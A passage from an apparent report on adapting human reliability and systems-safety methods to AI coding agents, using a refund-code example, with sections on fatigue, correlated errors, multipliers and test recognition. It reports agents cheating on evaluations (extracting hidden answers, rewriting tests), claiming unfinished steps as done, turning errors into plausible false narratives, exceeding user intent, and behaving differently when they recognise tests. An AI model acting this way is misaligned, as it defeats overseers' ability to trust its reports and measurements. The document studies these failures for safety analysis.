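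A language model helped identify the couplings and suggested patterns. For STPA, it generated about 250 scenarios, which a second instance of the model grouped into about 30 types. The researchers reviewed this work but warn that a model's suggestions can skew which failures people consider, so they present the results as candidates. They discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the controls they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

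None of the patterns comes with a probability. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* doesn't rank them, because public sources lack the necessary data on frequency and consequences. FRAM's website, in *Strengths & Weaknesses*, says that quantification is not a standard part of the method. Slater and Hill, in *An “intelligent” FMV (Fram Model Visualiser)*, describe newer software that adds probabilities, but a company would still need data on how its own functions vary.

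Carlucci and colleagues propose that AI developers periodically report operational data, including:

- the share of agent activity that monitoring covers;
- the time from an alert to an intervention;
- the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity;
- the quality of a sample of reviews;
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules.

Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

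The figures would be most useful if tracked over time. If exceptions accumulate, alerts take longer to handle and reviews get worse in the same months, that would support the first pattern. If the company tightens one control whenever it loosens another, that would count against the first pattern. A sudden fall in the monitor's catch rate after a model change would support the second.

The list is less suited to the third and fourth patterns. To test the third, a company could track how many of its tests the agent wrote and how often people later find those tests wrong. To test the fourth, it could hide the agent's explanation from a random half of its reviewers, plant the same faults for everyone, and compare how many faults each half misses.

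## Where the human frameworks hold and fail when the operator is a model

Human reliability analysis and FRAM both come from industries where people made most of the mistakes and machines mostly ran as designed. In the refund example, a model writes the code, so not every part of these methods still fits. The parts that help an analyst decide where to look hold up well, but the published numbers and several assumptions about who or what is doing the work do not.

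### Steps, conditions and recovery

An agent is easier to analyse than a technician in one respect, because the scaffold logs every tool call. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) uses research papers and GitHub engineering records to sort agent failures by the stage of work at which they occur and by who or what was responsible. The second label matters when, for example, the refund agent queries a column that someone renamed last night. The failure appears in the agent's step, but the database team is responsible for the repair.

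The consultancy Human Reliability Associates extends SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Analysis) to work that people and AI share. Its *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by Dominic Furniss, uses the example of a three-step job in which an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With an AI system, the job has seven steps. The AI monitors the reading, raises the alert and makes the adjustment, while people review its recommendation, confirm or override it, watch the result and check the log. People now do four steps instead of three, and each can fail in its own ways.

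Furniss also wants analysts to find out how people do the job before anyone automates it. In an intensive care unit he studied, experienced nurses sometimes gave an urgent drug without a prescription when no doctor was available. They didn't want management to know because they expected a ban. An AI system based on the written rules would have blocked them, so they would have had to delay treatment or bypass the system.

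He then adds failures and conditions to SHERPA's lists. The new failures include invented facts, confusion about what the AI is doing, and people bypassing its safeguards for good operational reasons. The new conditions include how rarely the system needs a person to act, how hard it is to take over, and whether staff can admit to workarounds. These are sensible questions for the refund team. But the company sells this kind of analysis. Furniss also gives no error counts, so his lists can't show how much any condition matters.

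In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) take the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error such as fatigue, distraction and lack of knowledge, and propose a counterpart for each in AI agents. The counterpart of fatigue is a task that needs more context than the agent can process, and the counterpart of distraction is text that draws the agent's attention away from its policies.

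Some of the human factors and their AI counterparts share little more than a name. In a person, lack of assertiveness means noticing a problem and not speaking up. The paper's table pairs it with output that isn't relevant enough for whoever uses it next, and the text separately links it to agents that lose track of scattered rules. Teaching people to speak up addresses only the first of these problems.

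Their argument about how to handle errors is stronger. Safety engineers accept that people will make mistakes, and design the surrounding system to catch them or limit the damage. Bellay and colleagues want the same for agents, while also trying to train the faults out of the model. They suggest passing data-heavy subtasks to other agents so that the main one keeps its instructions in view, restricting the commands an agent can issue, and having the agent work out the combined effect of its planned actions before it starts. They propose this as a research direction and test none of it, although the rule-enforcing software described in the section on tools is good evidence for restricting commands.

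Recovery needs one change when a model is involved, because a person whose database query fails will usually complain, but a model may not report the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. At least 28 times, an error signal never reached a person in a usable form. In the most dangerous cases, the model turned the error into fluent, plausible text. A comparable failure would be a refund team reading "refunds were stable last month" when the query had failed.

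That system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. The user found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. That figure leaves out failures nobody noticed and comes from one researcher's own system, so it doesn't measure how often people catch such failures. It is still a good reason to send a tool's raw error message to the supervisor by a route that doesn't let the model rewrite it.

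### How others adapted the methods

Adapting the methods is easier when a person remains the operator and the AI only advises. *Report 5* (2026), a summary on a researcher's own website, applies three NRC methods to AI-assisted nuclear operations. SPAR-H can take extra multipliers for the AI's reliability and the operator's trust in it, but its treatment of dependence can't handle the operator's response to an AI recommendation that itself follows an earlier action. IDHEAS-ECA needs the least change because it already treats coordination as a function that can fail. ATHEANA is used to find situations that make a wrong action seem right, and a confident but mistaken AI recommendation is an obvious one to add. All the values are illustrative, because no data from nuclear evaluations of AI existed as of April 2026.

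*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the calculation to limit what an AI may do in real time. Its software simulates the thinking of a control-room operator to predict confusion and delay, and a language model rates the working conditions using IDHEAS-ECA. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, the AI may only suggest an action, and a person has to approve it. This keeps people in charge, but if the risk is high because the operator is overloaded, the approval step gives another decision to a person the software has already rated as unreliable.

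Shin and Kim (2026) go further and propose that nuclear analysts move from estimating error probabilities to identifying unsafe commands with STPA. They argue that growing automation strains the traditional calculation, which starts from a predefined scenario and a critical action within it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects step-by-step probabilities for loss of control because there is no accepted way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has happened from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. This argument is convincing for rare catastrophes. Faulty refund rules, however, happen often enough to count, so an analyst can at least ask what a failure rate for them would mean.

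### A task with a stable error rate

In their paper on simulated nuclear crews, Xiao and colleagues point out that successive generations of human reliability methods share a basic unit, a single operator with a single error probability.

A single error rate for all operators is a simplification even when they are people. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks (4.25%), with individual rates from 2.33% to 6.98%. The lowest and highest rates fit very small counts, such as 2 and 6 errors in 86 tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference. Using 4.25% for everyone wouldn't be far wrong.

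A model's error rate can depend on things that hardly matter to a person, such as which of two equivalent phrasings a developer uses. Bellay and colleagues explain that this worries engineers because they count on small changes in input to cause small changes in output. Suppose the company tries twenty phrasings of the same refund task, and the agent fails 2% of the time on fifteen of them and 22% on the other five. The average failure rate is 7%, but no single phrasing has that rate, and a developer who tends to use the worse five sees eleven times as many failures as a colleague who uses the others.

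The company can still use a nominal rate if it samples phrasings the way researchers sample participants. It would collect real requests from many developers, run each several times, and report the average and the spread. The result would apply only to that mix of requests and to one version of the model in one scaffold, whereas THERP's tables are meant to apply much more generally.

### Fatigue, stress and time of day

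In HEART, people perform worse around three in the morning. A model has no body clock. The nearest equivalent is load on the provider's servers, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the reasons a model can give different results even with sampling randomness turned off. Varying output is not necessarily worse, though, and nothing suggests that agents write poorer refund code at busy times.

Long context is a better candidate for a model's equivalent of fatigue. As a session fills with code and tool results, an agent can lose track of an instruction it read at the start, much as a tired reviewer forgets the exclusion for delivery charges. But a reviewer needs a night's sleep to recover, whereas starting a new session clears an agent's context completely and at once. An agent can also be in this state in its first minute if someone pastes in a very long document.

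*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 test episodes in which agents built on 12 models had acted unsafely. In 93 of them (54.7%), the agent first acted unsafely within its first two turns, too early for a fatigue-like effect. Since such tests often present the temptation early, the figure doesn't measure how an agent behaves three hours into a session. The refund team could test this by giving the agent the same task in a fresh session, after three hours of work, and in a fresh session padded with as much irrelevant text as three hours of work produces. If the agent fails equally often in the last two, the amount of text is the cause, and shorter sessions should help.

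Pressure in the prompt is a weaker analogue of human stress. SPAR-H gives each level of stress a fixed multiplier, but no single multiplier could cover the results in the earlier work behind Ozer and colleagues' experiment, where agents that had received criticism cheated anywhere from never to always, depending on the model. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* traced 40 of its 170 failures to pressure, but that pressure came from an attacker trying to talk the agent into something, which is closer to a caller tricking a bank clerk than to a clerk working under stress.

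Bellay and colleagues describe two different counterparts in AI agents to the pressure that human operators face. Their table lists putting speed ahead of accuracy, while their text describes claiming to have finished every step, as when an agent does only the first and last of five steps but reports completing all five. The second is the more useful warning for the refund team, because they can check for it by comparing the agent's report with its log.

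### Operators who differ from one another

A hundred programmers at a company have somewhat different weaknesses. Suppose each has a 5% chance of misreading the rule on delivery charges, independently of the others. In a typical week when they all work on refund code, about five get it wrong, and the others are likely to notice. If a hundred copies of one agent share a blind spot, their average error rate can still be 5%, but in the extreme case every copy makes the same mistake in one week out of twenty and none makes an error in the other nineteen.

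Real copies fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

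Models from different companies also share errors, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that an audit measure how models behave instead of counting suppliers.

Some of the reported correlations deserve caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so all three errors on a question contain the same outcome. Three forecasters who put every question close to 50% for unrelated reasons would therefore also show a very high correlation. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independent and which models and questions the researcher compares.

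The concept of dependence applies well to model operators, even though the assumption that operators vary does not. The refund team can measure dependence between two candidate checkers by giving them the same hundred planted faults and counting how many they both miss.

### Slow change and steady machines

A programmer's error rate rarely changes suddenly, so a rate measured last year is a fair guide to this year. Analysts still use THERP's figures, which are more than forty years old. An error rate measured for an AI agent no longer applies once the company changes models, and the new model may be better at the work but worse in some other way.

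For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its less capable predecessor, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, it did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. A team that gave it 2,000 tasks a month could expect about five such actions, more than they would have expected from the previous model's rate.

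A model can also vary from one run to the next. FRAM's users normally assume that technology varies little and that people supply most of the variation. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption for the coding agent, and they suggest that FRAM may need a new category for functions that are neither human nor conventional technology. Rabanser and colleagues' results support them. Agents repeating the same task often used very different amounts of computation, especially on general assistant work, and many Gemini and Claude models took far more actions on hard tasks. A supervisor therefore can't plan a day's work from an agent's average session length, because the next session may take several times as long.

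### Operators who try to do the task

Human reliability methods mostly estimate how likely honest mistakes are, and FRAM also assumes that the operator is making an honest effort. Under that assumption, a task that passes its tests counts as a success, but an AI agent can pass the tests without making an honest effort to do the task.

METR (2026) encountered cheating in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

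| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. After METR (2026) updated the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a model's cheating rate depends partly on the test.

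(OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication. METR writes that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result, but also that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

The refund company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose that out of 100 tasks the agent solves 70 properly, fails 10 openly and cheats on 20, for instance by rewriting a test so that it passes. A worksheet records only one failure rate, which is 30% if the company counts cheating as failure, 10% if it counts cheating as success, and 12.5% if it discards the tasks where the agent cheated.

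For supervision, the first is the safest, but the company should also count cheating separately, because a reviewer is more likely to miss it than an open failure. An open failure is marked on the screen as failed, while a cheated task is marked as passed, and the experiment on silent defects showed how often people accept those. Applying one miss rate to the combined count would probably understate the number of faults that reach customers.

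### Behaviour in tests

Every rate in these calculations comes from a test, and the operator may recognise the test. Tests of people have the same problem, since crews in a training simulator know that they are in one. Researchers can at least guess that most people will take more care than usual when tested, but they are unsure whether models will take more care or less.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Both labels reduced compliance by similar amounts, which doesn't fit the simple worry that models behave well only when they think someone is grading them.

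Individual models reacted very differently to framing. Qwen2-7B complied 30 percentage points more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. In a separate test of a small DeepSeek model on 2,587 pairs of prompts, calling the task hypothetical cut clear refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance hardly changed, and ambiguous answers accounted for most of the difference. The results also depended on the scoring method. An AI judge found 21 significant framing effects out of 140, while a simple keyword count found one.

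In Nayan and colleagues' study of 37 models, even the best model was worse than people at telling a test from real use. It scored an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. AUROC is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, and 0.5 is guessing. On prompts designed to separate the format of a benchmark from the purpose of the conversation, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at the task did no better than guessing, because much of their apparent awareness was recognition of a format.

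A model's written responses also can't settle whether it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open models that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' written responses. The strength of the internal signal was almost unrelated to what the model wrote about that prompt, with correlations below 0.19. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from user chats, so the signal could partly reflect differences in format.

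Apollo Research, another group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested much less than GPT-5.5 did, Transformer reports. The model may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues also mention an opposite case, where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

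A deployer's best protection is to build the test from ordinary work. OpenAI takes real conversations users had with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. The refund company could do the same with last month's requests, then compare the agent's failure rate on them with the rate auditors find in a sample of its live changes. A large gap would show that the test rate is a poor predictor of the live rate, whether or not the agent had recognised the test.

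### Measuring a multiplier by running the task again

This kind of analysis is much easier with models than with people, because a company can have an agent do the same task two hundred times in an afternoon with no memory of earlier attempts. Human reviewers remember their earlier attempts, which is why HEART's multipliers depend on whatever experiments happened to exist.

Suppose the agent attempts 200 refund tasks with working tools and fails 10, then attempts 200 with faulty tools and fails 30. The failure rates are 5% and 15%, so the multiplier for faulty tools is 3. To find the uncertainty, an analyst works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

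√(1/10 − 1/200 + 1/30 − 1/200) = 0.35

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.69, and e^0.69 is about 2. The 95% interval therefore runs from 3 divided by 2 to 3 times 2, or from about 1.5 to 6. Four times as many runs in each condition would narrow it to between about 2.1 and 4.2. (An analyst who uses SPAR-H's correction for several bad conditions should enter the ratio of the odds, which is 3.35 here.)

The formula assumes 400 independent runs. If the 200 runs in each condition are 40 tasks attempted five times each, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, the runs provide less information. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, the standard error grows by a factor of √3 and the interval widens to between about 0.9 and 10, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Using the same 40 tasks in both conditions and comparing each task's results across them would recover some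 of the lost precision.

The company can also vary two conditions at once, which would help show whether their effects multiply or add. Human data have left that question open, and the company's answer would apply only to its agent. Suppose a vague request raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and faulty tools raise it from 5% to 15%. If the effects multiply, as in SPAR-H, the agent should fail 30% of the time when it has both. If they add, as in IDHEAS-ECA, it should fail 20% of the time. Telling these apart with any confidence would take about a thousand runs in each of the four conditions, which is feasible with an agent but not with a control-room crew.

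Two hundred runs are too few to measure rare failures. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks has an 82% chance of completing all 200 without a failure, and a ratio can't be calculated from zero failures.

A multiplier of 3 also applies to only one combination of model, scaffold and tasks. If engineers change the scaffold so that it retries failed calls automatically, most faults may never reach the agent and the multiplier could fall close to 1. A newer model might detect a corrupted result that the tested model accepts. A faulty tool has fewer chances to do harm in a task that needs one tool call than in one that needs thirty.

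The choice of test users also affects the measured error rate. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared agents serving simulated users with agents serving real ones. It counted an output error when the agent left out required information or included something wrong. The rate of these errors was 31.4% with simulated users and between 12.2% and 23.6% with real users, depending on the group. A multiplier measured with simulated customers could therefore be wrong for the company's real customers.

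The company should therefore record each multiplier with the model version, scaffold, tool faults and tasks used to measure it, and remeasure it when any of them changes. It should measure the reviewers separately, because faulty tools may also make the agent's mistakes harder for them to see.

| Framework element | Human meaning | Closest model counterpart | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
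| Task analysis | The steps a person carries out | Prompts, tool calls and results in the log | Yes, with the handovers between people and AI added |
| Error-provoking conditions | Time, training, tools, interface, team | Step limits, training and instructions, tool faults, data formats, other agents | The questions do; the ratings don't |
| Recovery | Someone notices the error and corrects it | Blocked calls, raw error messages, undo | Yes, if errors bypass the model's own account |
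| Nominal error rate | How often a typical person fails at a type of task | Failure rate of one model version and scaffold over a stated mix of requests | Only as a new measurement |
| Multiplier | A published factor for a bad condition | Ratio of failure rates in repeated runs | The idea does; the published values don't |
| Fatigue | Decline over hours of work | Long or cluttered context | Partly; a new session clears it |
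| Stress | Worse performance under strain | Urgent or critical wording | Weakly; the effect differs greatly between models |
| Time of day | Worse performance at night | None known | No |
| Experience | Months or years in the job | Model version and the text it reads in each session | No; it can change in a day |
| Differences between operators | People have different weaknesses | Copies share theirs, and other models share some | No |
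| Dependence between checks | One person's miss makes another's more likely | Correlated errors | Yes, and the company can measure it |
| Steady technology | Machines vary less than people | Variation between identical runs | No |
| Honest effort | People attempt the task as intended | Cheating and rule-breaking | No; count these separately |
| Simulator trials | Crews who know it is an exercise | Tests that the model may recognise | With caution, and a comparison with live work |
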